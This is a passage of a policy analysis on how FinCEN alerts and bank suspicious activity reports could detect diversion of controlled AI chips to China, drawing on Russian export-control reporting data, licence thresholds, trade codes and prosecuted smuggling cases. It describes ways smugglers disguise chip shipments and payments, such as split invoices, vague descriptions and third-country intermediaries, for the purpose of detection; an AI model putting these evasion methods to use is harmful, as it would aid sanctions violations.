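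In the second example, an American underwater technology company sent a refund to an ecological centre in Russia between April and June 2022, although the original payment had come from a company in Hong Kong. The Hong Kong company sold seabed survey instruments, and its Chinese parent was on the Entity List for acquiring US goods to help Russia monitor submarines. A search for the payer's name alone might have missed the connection, because the listed company was the parent.

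The third is weaker. Over about ten months from March 2022, Azerbaijani and Chinese companies wired money to an American manufacturer of radio frequency products. The bank thought the manufacturer might be selling products with military uses and the buyers might be passing them on to Russia. FinCEN's summary mentions no Russian payer, address or owner. The bank may have had more evidence than FinCEN published, but on these facts alone the sales could easily have been legitimate.

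FinCEN also found that the American companies had usually begun dealing with their Russian customers before the invasion, and that some continued afterwards. In Central Asia, subsidiaries and affiliates of Russian companies bought electronic components and aircraft parts from suppliers that had previously sold to the Russian companies themselves. A bank is well placed to notice this if it has several years of records on the supplier, but less so if both the buyer and the supplier are new to it.

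The analysis provides almost no evidence of whether the May 2023 alert worked. That alert introduced the nine customs codes and the start date, but FinCEN stopped counting reports less than eight weeks later. Banks needed time to change their software and file, so most of the 333 reports must be responses to the June 2022 alert, which had general flags and a list of ECCNs. The codes and the date look like the best parts of the Russia alerts to copy for chips, but there is no published evidence that they improved reporting.

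### How far to trust the billion

The total of almost $1 billion is too high in some respects and too low in others. It includes attempted payments that never went through. It also includes amended and follow-up reports on the same activity, so if a bank reported $4 million of payments and later filed a corrected version, the $4 million could be counted twice.

Some of the transactions took place long before the controls existed. The earliest date from April 2016, almost six years before the invasion, when Russian companies could buy many of these goods without a licence. Banks often include a customer's older payments for context. FinCEN now includes a general warning in its analyses that reported amounts may contain typing errors, transfers between accounts and a subject's lawful business.

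FinCEN may also have missed relevant reports, because it counted only those that carried the key term. Money Laundering Watch's *Russian Oligarchs and Suspicious Financial Flows* (2023) describes another FinCEN analysis, which covered 454 reports on Russian oligarchs filed between March and October 2022. Of these, 170 (37%) did not mention FinCEN's alerts on Russia. If banks left out the export-control term equally often, the 333 reports would correspond to about 530 relevant ones. This is a rough guess, because the two subjects differ and the oligarch reports came from the first months after the invasion.

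The total also excludes transactions that banks failed to notice. Anthony Rapa, a trade lawyer at Blank Rome, made this point to Global Trade Review and also said that the figure seemed high for illicit diversion. That last remark treats the whole billion as diversion, but it is the value of transactions that banks found suspicious, and nobody has published how much of it involved an actual violation.

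### Later counts

FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2022* (2023) contains the earliest of several other counts of the Russian term. Matthew Axelrod of BIS gave three more, in speeches in July and September 2023, both published as *Remarks as Prepared for Delivery* (2023), and in his December testimony to a House subcommittee, *Statement of Matthew S. Axelrod* (2023).

| Date | Reports with the Russian term | Share that BIS had used |
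|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2022 | 62 | not given |
| 12 July 2023 | 333 | not given |
| 26 July 2023 | over 300 | nearly one third |
| 28 September 2023 | over 400 | nearly one third |
| 12 December 2023 | over 500 | nearly one fifth |

Reporting grew slowly. Banks filed between four and five reports a week in the first three months, then almost seven a week until July 2023, and at least seven or eight a week for the rest of that year. The May 2023 alert and the publicity around FinCEN's analysis may each have contributed to the last increase. No later count of reports using the Russian term seems to be public.

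FinCEN has published one count for FIN-2023-GLOBALEXPORT, the term for export-control evasion worldwide that is unrelated to Russia. FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025) says that banks and other institutions used the term in about 250 reports between 6 November 2023 and the end of September 2024. That is just over five reports a week, fewer than they were filing with the Russia-related term.

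Export Compliance Daily's *New Joint Alert With FinCEN Will Result in More Export Enforcement Leads* reports that BIS hoped the new term would produce leads on advanced semiconductors, quantum technologies and hypersonics. FinCEN has not published how many of the 250 reports concerned any of these technologies. Axelrod told Congress that the term would also bring in reports on Iran and illicit firearms trafficking. Even if a fifth of the 250 reports were about AI chips, there would be only about one a week.

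The next annual review, FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), lists that year's alerts and their dates but not how many reports each one drew. FinCEN's lists of trend analyses for fiscal years 2024 and 2025 include none on export controls. The public evidence on the global term is therefore a single rounded number.

For a specialised alert, 250 reports is not particularly low. In the same fiscal year, FinCEN received about 320 reports that cited its alert on Hamas financing and about 210 that cited a notice on counterfeit passport cards, though it issued that notice only in April. An alert on a widespread crime can draw far more. FinCEN's June 2022 advisory on financial exploitation of the elderly drew 19,395 reports in its first three and a half months.

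FinCEN's alert on Russian sanctions evasion, issued on 7 March 2022, is a more instructive comparison. By the end of September 2022, it had drawn 923 reports, or about 31 a week, more than six times the early rate for the export-control alert. Both alerts were about Russia and went to the same banks in the same year. One likely reason for the gap is that sanctions apply mostly to named people and companies, and banks already had software to search for names but nothing comparable for goods.

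### What BIS did with the reports

Two days after the first alert, Axelrod (2022) predicted in *BIS's 2022 Update Conference on Export Controls and Policy* that the code would let investigators review SARs more quickly and should help lead to enforcement actions. By July 2023, he reported that nearly a third of the filings had helped BIS start investigations, advance existing ones or develop "Entity List packages", the files that support a proposal to list a company.

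Axelrod's figures are hard to reconcile. Nearly a third of 300 reports in July is about 100, and nearly a third of 400 in September is about 130, but nearly a fifth of 500 in December is only about 100. The cumulative number of reports BIS has used shouldn't fall. BIS may have adopted a stricter definition, or Axelrod may have repeated the July fraction in September without recalculating it. If he did, BIS had found little use by December for the reports that arrived in the second half of 2023, though investigators had also had less time to work on those. Either way, about 100 useful reports by the end of 2023 is a safer estimate than any of the percentages.

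"Useful" covers outcomes of very different importance. BIS may have sent an agent a lead that produced nothing, added a bank record to a nearly finished case, or found a smuggling network it had never heard of. Axelrod did not break down the total by outcome. In FinCEN's press release on the September 2023 analysis, he confirmed that BIS had used the reports to begin investigations and add companies to the Entity List. According to the analysis, which gives no numbers or examples, the reports also led to detentions and seizures of goods when BIS combined them with its own enforcement data.

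By September 2023, BIS had put over 600 companies and people on the Entity List because they supported the Russian military, and over 60 of them were in third countries. Kurland, Axelrod's deputy, put the number of third-country parties tied to Russian evasion at almost 250 by April 2024 (*Statement of Kevin J. Kurland*, 2024). Bank reports may have been especially helpful in listing third-country parties, since an intermediary has to pay its American supplier. However, BIS analysts also use export licence applications, overseas inspections and intelligence, and BIS has not published how many listings relied on a SAR.

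It is also unclear whether suspicious activity reports (SARs) led to the prosecutions. Maxim Marchenko, a Russian citizen living in Hong Kong, used shell companies to buy tiny American-made displays of a kind used in rifle scopes and night-vision goggles. He pleaded guilty in February 2024 to money laundering and smuggling. That same month, Kristina Puzyreva pleaded guilty to a money laundering conspiracy for her part in sending drone and missile components to Russia. The charges show that payments mattered in both cases, but Kurland summarizes them without saying how the investigations began. Officials may not normally reveal that a SAR exists, so the lack of any public case that started with one is weak evidence that no case did.

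At the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), bank reports seem to support criminal investigations more often than they start them. In fiscal year 2025, 11.7% of the investigations that IRS criminal investigators opened originated in a Bank Secrecy Act filing, usually a SAR. In 88.6% of newly opened cases, the main subject appeared in at least one such filing. If BIS agents work in a similar way, most of the hundred or so useful SARs probably supported investigations that already existed. Tax crime leaves more traces in bank records than smuggling does, so the share of export cases that start with a SAR could well be lower than 11.7%.

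BIS may also have received relevant reports that lacked the key term. FinCEN Director Andrea Gacki told Congress in February 2024 that her staff had reviewed more than 16,000 Russia-related filings since the invasion and had referred more than 3,000 of them to law enforcement and other agencies (*Statement of FinCEN Director Andrea Gacki before the House Committee*). The 500 reports with the export-control term would be about 3% of the 16,000. FinCEN's analysts could have found evidence of smuggling in some of the others, but Gacki did not say how many referrals went to BIS.

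The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) assesses what BIS did in fiscal years 2022 and 2023 to detect violations of the controls on Russia and Belarus. Those two years include the first fifteen months of the Russian key term. In May 2026 the inspector general requested an action plan on the audit's recommendations within 60 days.

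### Few reports about large sums

FinCEN's *Human Smuggling* (2026) covers 67,540 reports filed from 2023 to 2025 on the smuggling of people into the United States, with a total value of more than $4.9 billion. There were only 333 reports on Russian export controls, but most of the difference comes from the type of institution that filed.

| | Russian export controls | Human smuggling, all filers | Human smuggling, banks and credit unions |
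|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 333 | 67,540 | 2,075 |
| Reports per week | 6 | 431 | 13 |
| Total value | almost $1 billion | over $4.9 billion | about $3 billion |
| Average value | $3 million | $73,000 | $1.4 million |

Money services businesses filed about 97% of the human smuggling reports. Their reports averaged $7,961, with a median of $3,560, and typically described a person sending money to someone in Latin America. Banks and credit unions filed only 2,075 reports, but these accounted for about 61% of the total value. The export-control alert produced about half as many reports per week as banks and credit unions filed on human smuggling, with about twice the average value.

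Even this comparison somewhat favours the human-smuggling alert, because the SAR form has a box for human smuggling but none for export-control evasion. For human smuggling, FinCEN counted every report in which the filer had ticked the box or used the key term, so the count also included reports by people who had never read the alert.

The human smuggling reports also show that a few companies can account for much of the reporting. Three money services businesses filed 86% of their industry's human smuggling reports, and one of them filed 27,879. Many reports used similar language, and 59% gave the lack of a verifiable family connection between sender and recipient as a reason for suspicion. A remittance company can routinely check for that in every transfer. Banks have no equally simple check for whether a payment is for an AI server. If someone found one, two or three large banks could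 multiply the number of reports by adopting it.

FinCEN could also compare the human smuggling reports with an independent measure of the activity. Filings fell by 62% between 2024 and 2025. Illegal crossings of the southwest border also fell, and in May 2025 they were 93% lower than a year earlier. A drop in smuggling therefore probably explains much of the drop in reports. If reports about AI chips fell by 62%, it would be much harder to tell whether smugglers had given up, found a better method or moved to banks that pay less attention.

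Cases involving foreign governments and elites often produce a few reports about large sums. The 454 oligarch reports described tens of billions of dollars, an average of more than $40 million each, and banks and other depository institutions filed 78% of them. AI servers are expensive and companies pay for them through banks, so a chip alert would probably also produce a few reports about large sums.

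One analyst can read six reports a week in full and follow up on the names in them, which would be impossible with 431. Details in the narrative, such as a product name or a shipping company, are therefore likely to reach someone who can use them. But each missing report matters more. Investigators lose little if a bank forgets the key term on one remittance of $3,560, but the average export-control report covers $3 million and five subjects.

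Statistics from so few reports are also unreliable. At five subjects per report, all 17 Cypriot subjects could come from three or four filings, perhaps about a single network. A drafter using the country table to choose which places to name in an alert would have very little evidence for the last few rows.

FinCEN used a better method for a later analysis of Iranian shadow banking, the networks through which Iran moves money despite sanctions. According to Compliance Week's *FinCEN flags $9 billion in Iranian shadow-banking activity*, FinCEN looked only at transactions made in 2024 but included reports filed as late as July 2025. This allowed time for late reports and produced an estimate of about $9 billion for one year, which FinCEN can compare with later years. The Russian analysis selected reports by filing date, so its billion-dollar total covers more than seven years of transactions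 and can't serve as a baseline.

### Whether less reached Russia

The alerts were meant to make it harder for Russia to get the goods. In September 2023, Axelrod said that global semiconductor exports to Russia had declined steadily since the invasion, and that the Russian military had to rely on contraband, workarounds and lower-quality chips. In the same speech, he cited a *Washington Post* article about a Russian drone factory where more than 90% of the electronic components were based on Western designs. He added that such parts usually reached Russia through third countries, including China and the former Soviet republics.

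Both of Axelrod's observations can be true. Trade statistics record the destination that exporters declare, so a box of chips declared for Kyrgyzstan counts as an export to Kyrgyzstan even if it ends up in a Russian factory. Recorded exports to Russia can therefore fall further than the actual supply. Axelrod also had an interest in presenting the controls as a success.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had no such interest and had two more years of evidence. GAO's *Russia Sanctions and Export Controls* (2025) concludes that the restrictions hindered but did not completely prevent Russia from obtaining critical technologies. This is probably the best short answer available, though it covers export restrictions as a whole, not just the alerts.

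It is much harder to credit any of the effect to the alerts. According to Axelrod, the decline began with the invasion, four months before the first alert. Dozens of other governments were imposing controls at the same time, and BIS agents contacted more than 800 American companies that had exported to Russia or whose parts had been found in Russian weapons. The number of useful SARs was small by comparison.

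BIS's work with exporters produced a more direct result. BIS gave electronics distributors the names of specific customers who fitted one of the three import patterns in its May 2023 guidance, and some companies then cancelled orders to prevent diversion. Those cancellations stopped the goods before they shipped, whereas a SAR usually arrives after the payment and often after the shipment.

The alerts may still have had effects that a count of SARs would not show. A bank that read them might have questioned a customer, refused a payment or closed an account. A distributor might have dropped a buyer because its bank kept asking about the end user. Entity List additions that drew on bank reports would also have made it harder for intermediaries to buy again. These effects are plausible, but no one has published measurements of them.

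Trade data would not isolate the influence of banks, because BIS gave exporters the same nine priority codes that banks had, in separate guidance in May 2023. If Russia's imports under those codes fell clearly after that month compared with its imports of similar electronics that were not on the list, the exporters' response to the guidance could explain some or all of the fall.

The agencies had also set no clear standard for success. GAO recommended that they define objectives with targets for the Russian sanctions and export controls and then assess their progress. Commerce and Treasury agreed.

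## Defining the goods: recognising controlled AI chips and servers in bank records

The Russian alerts could describe the goods loosely, but the rules for AI chips are more selective. A server that an American company can ship to Germany without a licence needs one for Malaysia, and a Chinese company may be able to buy one Nvidia model lawfully but not another. Whoever drafts an alert has to know these distinctions and find some other way for banks to recognise the goods, because the legal definition depends on a performance figure that invoices don't show.

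### How BIS measures a chip

Advanced AI chips have the ECCN 3A090. Boards and computers that contain them have 4A090. Whether a chip falls under 3A090 depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP), which BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add calculations, in trillions, that the chip can theoretically perform each second. AI models consist largely of such calculations. The bit length is the size of the numbers involved, typically 16, 8 or 4 bits. Chip makers count each multiply-and-add as two operations, which is why the formula has a 2 in it. The speeds on their datasheets already include this doubling, so one can multiply the advertised speed in teraflops (trillions of operations per second) by the bit length. If a chip works with several sizes of number, the highest result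 counts.

Nvidia's datasheet lists the H200 at 1,979 teraflops for 16-bit numbers, but that speed relies on "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in the data. BIS counts the speed without sparsity, which is half as much, or 989.5 teraflops. Multiplying by 16 gives a TPP of 15,832, which matches the figure in *BIS Reverses Course*, an article by the data-centre contractor Introl. The TPP is the same for 8-bit numbers, because the chip is twice as fast but the numbers are half as long. A drafter who used the sparsity figure would get 31,664 and wrongly conclude that BIS would refuse to let any H200 go to China.

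A chip falls under 3A090.a if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The density test stops manufacturers from avoiding the limit by selling several small chips in place of one large one. Paragraph 3A090.b covers some weaker chips. Chips with a TPP below 4,800 are exempt if the manufacturer neither designs nor markets them for data centres.

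The H200's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, also exceeds the threshold, with a TPP of about 5,285, so not all controlled chips are data-centre chips.

### Which sales need a licence

The table shows the rules as of December 2026 for chips under 3A090.a and servers containing them. Country Group D:5 is BIS's list of more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Iran and North Korea. Group D:1 covers countries that raise national-security concerns, and D:4 covers those that raise missile concerns. Together they include much of Central Asia and the Gulf.

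| Sale | Licence |
|---|---|
| From the United States to China or Macau, up to about the level of an H200 | Required; BIS decides case by case |
| From the United States to China or Macau, more powerful chips | Required; BIS normally refuses |
| From a third country to China or Macau, any controlled chip | Required; BIS normally refuses |
| Anywhere else, to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Group D:5 or Macau | Required; BIS normally refuses |
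| To Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Required since 19 November 2026, except for qualifying US-headquartered companies |
| To most other countries in Groups D:1 and D:4 | Required |
| To any country, for a data centre that gives Chinese or other D:5 companies large amounts of computing power | Required since 19 November 2026 |
| To most other countries, such as Germany or Japan | Usually not required |

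The sales now open to Chinese buyers complicate an alert the most. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in effect since January, a chip can qualify for case-by-case review if it has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth, the speed at which it exchanges data with its memory, below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies easily, and AMD's MI325X just qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,800. Nvidia's newer B200 doesn't qualify because its TPP is about 36,000.

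Total shipments of the product to China and Macau also may not exceed half of what customers in the United States have received for domestic use. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment before it leaves, and the Chinese recipient must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

The Washington think tank IFP (2026) estimated that the January policy could permit sales of up to one million chips. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, by the policy institute IAPS, put the figure at about 890,000. Both figures are estimated ceilings, not counts of chips sold, but with so many legal sales possible, a bank can't treat every Chinese payment for Nvidia hardware as probable smuggling.

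The opening applies only to exports from the United States. If a dealer in Singapore resells an H200 to a company in Shenzhen, that is a reexport. BIS will presumably refuse to license it, even if it would have licensed the same sale made directly from the United States. It therefore matters whom the Chinese company is paying. An American exporter selling lawfully should also be able to show its bank the licence and the laboratory's test results, both of which a smuggler would have to forge.

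The buyer's location can also be misleading. In May 2026, BIS reminded exporters in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that they need a licence to supply these items to companies that are headquartered in Group D:5 or Macau, or have an ultimate parent there, wherever those companies are located. BIS had introduced this requirement in November 2023. It covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Dublin, although a payment message from the subsidiary would show only an Irish name and address.

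### The remote-access rule of November 2026

A Chinese company can use a chip without possessing it by renting time on servers in Malaysia and sending its data there over the internet. BIS long treated such rentals as outside its authority. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces that position to a 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the export rules.

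BIS narrowed the gap with an interim final rule, filed on 16 November 2026 and effective from 19 November. Its announcement used the administration's new term for AI hardware, "super intelligence (SI) chips and servers", and said that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule (BIS, 2026). The Treasury is FinCEN's parent department and already has a direct interest in this control, which should make a joint alert easier to propose.

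The rule still controls goods rather than cloud services as such. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer covered items that it knows will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Group D:5 or Macau. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 in aggregate TPP. Both law firms make clear that the restrictions depend on where the customer is headquartered, although CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) described them as covering data centres in embargoed countries.

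BIS counts two buildings together if they share resources and work as a unit over a network, so an operator can't stay below the threshold just by dividing a Chinese customer's work between them. If an operator buys chips for European customers and their use later changes to serving Chinese customers above the threshold, a transfer at that point can need a licence, even if the current holder had no part in the original sale. The rule also applies to American-origin chips inside foreign-made servers, however small their share of the server's value.

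Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Rental payments from Chinese companies to these data centres may therefore be lawful for now. Many earlier payments were probably lawful too, given BIS's previous position, although Morrison Foerster notes that BIS makes contestable claims in the rule about the legality of past arrangements. A bank reviewing several years of cloud payments would need clear instructions about which ones to report.

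The same rule introduced the licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. CyberScoop reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had found a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion in these five countries. A sale of servers to an independent Malaysian company usually needed no licence in October 2026 but needs one now. An alert has to give the date the requirement took effect, or banks will report many sales that were legal at the time.

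### What 12,000,000 TPP costs

The H100, the H200's predecessor, has the same processing speed in its main server version and so the same TPP of 15,832. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, so the 758th chip crosses the threshold. The H100 also comes as a slower plug-in card with a TPP of about 12,100, and an operator would need 992 of those. Newer chips reach the threshold in much smaller numbers:

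| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 | Eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 95 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,800 | 577 | 73 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 42 |

New H100s have typically sold for roughly $25,000 to $40,000 each, so 758 of them would cost about $19 million to $30 million, excluding the rest of the servers, the network and the building. For newer hardware, trade statistics give a rough guide. In *No Red Flags*, an article for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) calculated average values of $350,000 to $450,000 per unit for servers traded through Indonesia and Malaysia. At those prices, 42 servers would cost about $15 million to $19 million.

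A bank may never see a payment that large, since the operator can buy the servers in batches and from several suppliers. It may instead see rental payments for chips. At an illustrative $2 an hour for each chip, a customer using 758 H100s around the clock would pay about $1.1 million a month, which looks much like any other large cloud bill.

The threshold also does not apply to physical smuggling. Shipping a single controlled chip to China without a licence is a violation. One server costs about $400,000, so the hypothetical $1.8 million wire to the New Jersey computer dealer would pay for four servers, less than a tenth of the number needed to reach the data-centre threshold. An alert that included only the 12,000,000 figure could lead banks to ignore payments of this size.

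### HS codes

Banks see HS codes mainly in the papers for letters of credit and export loans. AI hardware travels under different codes depending on how much of the computer is already assembled:

| Goods | Usual HS code | Lawful goods with the same code |
|---|---|---|
| Separate chips | 8542.31 | Processors and controllers for phones, cars and appliances |
| Accelerator boards | 8473.30 or 8471.80 | Motherboards, gaming cards and other computer parts |
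| Complete servers | 8471.50 | Office servers and desktop computer units |

All of these codes cover far more uncontrolled goods than controlled ones. The nine codes from the May 2023 alert wouldn't be enough to find AI chips. They include 8542.31, but AI chips mostly reach users on boards or inside servers, and none of the nine covers a complete server. Both 8471.50 and 8471.80 are on the longer Russian list, so some banks and data firms already search for them.

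Computing power rented over the internet has no HS code, so any part of an alert that covers the remote-access rule would have to rely on descriptions such as "GPU hours" or "cluster rental" and on who the customer is.

### ECCNs

The ECCN best indicates whether an item is legally controlled. An invoice marked 3A090.a or 4A090.a describes a controlled item, and very few other goods share those numbers. But banks hardly ever see ECCNs, except on a copy of a licence or in an exporter's own compliance papers, and an exporter that classifies its goods correctly is less likely to be a smuggler.

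Some AI hardware falls under other ECCNs, with a ".z" added to show that it also meets the AI chip limits. *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* includes these ".z" items among those needing a licence for companies headquartered in China. A list on JD Supra, from the January 2025 rule that BIS has since largely rescinded, has ".z" entries under 3A001, 4A003, 4A004, 4A005, 5A004 and 5A992.

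The code 5A992.z could easily mislead a bank. Without the ".z", 5A992 covers ordinary products with encryption, including many laptops and phones, which exporters can ship to most of the world without a licence. If a clerk leaves off the suffix, the record of an AI server will look like one for ordinary office equipment. An alert should print the full codes and explain the suffix, but ECCNs are unlikely to help banks find many cases.

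### Product names and part numbers

Chip names such as H100, B200 and MI325X appear on quotations, purchase orders and invoices, and occasionally in the memo line of a wire transfer. Software can easily search for them, but they are short and other manufacturers use similar names. Cisco sells an ordinary server called the UCS B200, and Corsair sells a cooler for home computers called the H100i. A bank would get fewer false matches by requiring a second word nearby, such as "Nvidia", "HGX" or "GPU".

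An invoice for a server may not name the chips inside it. Dell's PowerEdge XE9680, for example, holds eight accelerators, and the buyer can choose among several models from Nvidia, AMD and Intel. The server's name is good evidence that the shipment contains AI hardware, but it doesn't show whether the chips are H200s, which BIS might license for China.

Manufacturers' part numbers are much more precise. Resellers list the plug-in version of the H100, for example, as 900-21010-0000-000. A number that long is very unlikely to match anything else by accident. Part numbers appear on detailed invoices and packing lists, so a bank would mostly find them in the files for letters of credit and trade loans. Nvidia, AMD and the server makers could give BIS a complete list, which would be more useful than any list the banks could assemble themselves.

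A seller can also easily avoid a match on names or part numbers by writing just "computer equipment". Even a perfect match only identifies the product, since an H200 going to a laboratory in Texas has the same part number as one going to Shenzhen without a licence.

### Unit prices

Price is harder to disguise because the seller wants to be paid in full. An ordinary business server might cost $5,000 to $30,000, while an eight-chip AI server costs several hundred thousand dollars. Very few lawful computer products cost that much, mainly mainframes, large storage systems and AI servers sold to permitted customers. Price helps identify an AI server only when the purchase is known to be computer equipment, since machine tools and medical scanners cost as much.

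Nanos and colleagues apply this reasoning to trade statistics. The HS code for servers also covers general-purpose machines, but they argue that an average price of about $400,000 per unit must reflect a large share of AI servers. A bank can apply the same reasoning to a single invoice. Suppose a trading company in Penang asks its bank to finance 20 "computer units" under 8471.50 for $8 million. The description and code are unremarkable, but the price is $400,000 per unit, so the bank can reasonably ask which chips are inside.

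This only works if the bank knows the quantity, which a wire transfer doesn't show. Sellers can also hide the price by invoicing the chassis, the boards and "software" separately, or by using a different company for each.

A drafter would do better to set a low minimum price than to state the market price, which changes quickly. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that the black-market price of a rack with Nvidia's B300 chips had surged to $2.8 million. That could mean anything from $39,000 to $350,000 per chip, because a rack can hold one eight-chip server or, in Nvidia's densest systems, 72 chips. A minimum of perhaps $100,000 per computer would include all of these systems and exclude most ordinary servers, without needing an update each time prices rise. It would miss single boards, which names and part numbers identify better.

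HS codes, product names and prices are therefore worth listing together, because a bank with an invoice might recognise the goods from any two of them. If the bank has only a wire transfer record, it has to start from the parties to the payment.

### Evidence to replace the recovered weapons

Seizures of AI hardware would give BIS evidence as exact as that from the parts recovered from Russian weapons. An agent who opens a crate can record the server model, part numbers and serial numbers, and the manufacturer can often identify the unit's first buyer. BIS could then compare the contents with the invoice and learn how smugglers describe the goods. But seizures cover only the shipments that inspectors caught, and inspectors tend to look where they have found something before.

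Court records provide details that inspecting a crate can't, including prices, false descriptions and the companies that paid. But by the time prosecutors publish an indictment, the chips in it may be a generation old, so the records are more useful for learning how chips are disguised than for listing current products.

Export data are faster and cover far more trade. Nanos and colleagues report that China records importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan records exporting to China. Part of this gap is innocent, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it sent them. A server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China appears in China's figures as Taiwanese. The gap is suspicious because the average value per unit rose sharply in 2026. Nanos and colleagues put the trade visible in public statistics at about $11 billion or more for the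 year, which would be about 27,500 servers at $400,000 each.

The article goes too far in calling these public figures "infallible". Some customs declarations may count a whole rack as one unit while others count each server in it, and the averages mix AI servers with ordinary ones. Still, counting errors would have to be very common for cheap office servers to appear as $400,000 machines. A reexport of controlled chips to China is also very unlikely to have a licence. The data are good evidence that AI servers are reaching China through Southeast Asia and of the codes they are shipped under, but they can't show which models are involved or who bought them.

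BIS would get the most from these sources by using trade data to choose the HS codes and countries, and seizures and court records to choose the product names and descriptions. It could then check these choices against the manufacturers' sales records.

### How often to revise the list

Although the Russian list grew quickly, the goods on it changed slowly, so a ceramic capacitor that mattered in 2023 probably still matters. AI hardware changes faster, as Nvidia now releases a new generation or a major upgrade roughly every year.

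The law has changed even faster. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* cites press reports suggesting that, after the October 2023 revision, updates would come at least annually. In December 2024, BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory used beside AI processors. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, and in May it announced that it would not enforce the rule. In 2026 it opened the H200 route to China in January, restated the headquarters requirement in May and adopted the remote-access rule in November. Including the original controls of October 2022 and the October 2023 revision, BIS took eight significant steps in just over four years, about one every seven months.

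An alert that listed every product name and price in its main text would soon be out of date. FinCEN and BIS could instead keep the alert short and link it to a dated list on BIS's website, as BIS did with its high-priority codes for Russia. It would be reasonable to review the list every six months and whenever BIS changes a licence requirement. Old names should stay on the list after newer chips appear, because a second-hand H100 still needs a licence for export to China. Each entry should give the date its control began, and the H200 entry should explain that some direct exports to China may have a licence. The public comment period on the November rule ends on 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster encourages companies to comment on the 12,000,000 threshold, among other points, so that number may be among the first to need changing.

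## Collecting the evidence: how money moved in prosecuted chip-diversion cases

A bank that sees only a wire transfer must judge it by the parties and their past payments, so whoever drafts an alert on chip diversion needs to know what those parties and payments looked like in real cases. For Russia, FinCEN could draw on 333 bank reports. It has published no analysis of bank reports on AI chips, so criminal cases are the best public evidence.

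This section draws on seven cases up to December 2026, six from the United States and one from Singapore. Defendants pleaded guilty in two of them, and a third probably led to a prison sentence. Most of the rest is prosecutors' allegations, some of which may turn out to be wrong.

### Operation Gatekeeper

The Texas investigation Operation Gatekeeper has the clearest payment trail, and the main buyer, Alan Hao Hsu, has admitted his part. Hsu founded Hao Global in November 2014 and left it inactive until October 2024, according to Covering Katy News. The company then began ordering Nvidia chips from a vacant office suite near Houston. By May 2025 it had bought or tried to buy 3,872 H100s and 3,160 H200s for $160,815,000, according to court documents cited in Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025). That is about $22,900 per chip, slightly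 below the usual price, so a bank looking for buyers who overpay would not have flagged the purchases.

The supplier was the computer maker Lenovo. The Wire China reports that nothing in the court documents indicates Lenovo took part in the scheme, and Lenovo says Hsu gave it false paperwork.

Hsu and his company, Hao Global, received more than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. The Chinese buyers also paid through intermediaries in Thailand, Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan, so the payment messages Hsu's bank received would often have shown a country other than China. Hao Global paid Lenovo $53 million, which is so close to the total received that most of the money probably passed straight through the account.

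On 15 January 2025, for example, Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company, wired Hao Global $1.5 million. Two days later, Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on 300 baseboards, circuit boards that each hold up to eight chips. The full order was worth $55.6 million, or about $185,000 per baseboard. On an invoice, the boards would easily have exceeded a $100,000 minimum price, but the bank saw only a deposit of less than 3% of the total. It would have had to ask Hsu for the purchase order to learn about the full order.

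It had good reasons to ask. A company that had done no business for ten years was suddenly receiving millions of dollars from several countries and sending the money to one computer maker. One payer was a logistics company, which would normally be paid to move goods rather than buy them. An analyst could have recognized all this as strange without understanding the hardware.

The payments to Lenovo were much less informative than the incoming foreign wires, because to Lenovo's bank, a Texas company paying a computer maker looks like any other customer. The sale itself also needed no licence. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that even Chinese companies operating in the United States can freely buy these chips there.

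Lenovo could have noticed that a customer with no history was placing very large orders. Its compliance staff did ask who would use the chips. Hsu told them the first order, 60 baseboards for $10.8 million, was for an American user and the second was for an AI company in Thailand.

A bank report might have arrived in time to stop part of the second order. If Hsu's bank had become suspicious on the day of the Fortune Global payment and taken the full 30 days to file, FinCEN would have had the report on 14 February. BIS agents detained the first part of that order in Atlanta ten days later, on 24 February. A few weeks of internal review would have used up that margin.

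The agents' reason for stopping the Atlanta shipment isn't public, although CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China* reports that the shipping information was wrong. In early May, agents "received information" about chips in a New Jersey warehouse. They seized more than $30 million worth of equipment there. The Wire China could not establish who had supplied the information, but Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling at IAPS, said a person had reported the chips voluntarily.

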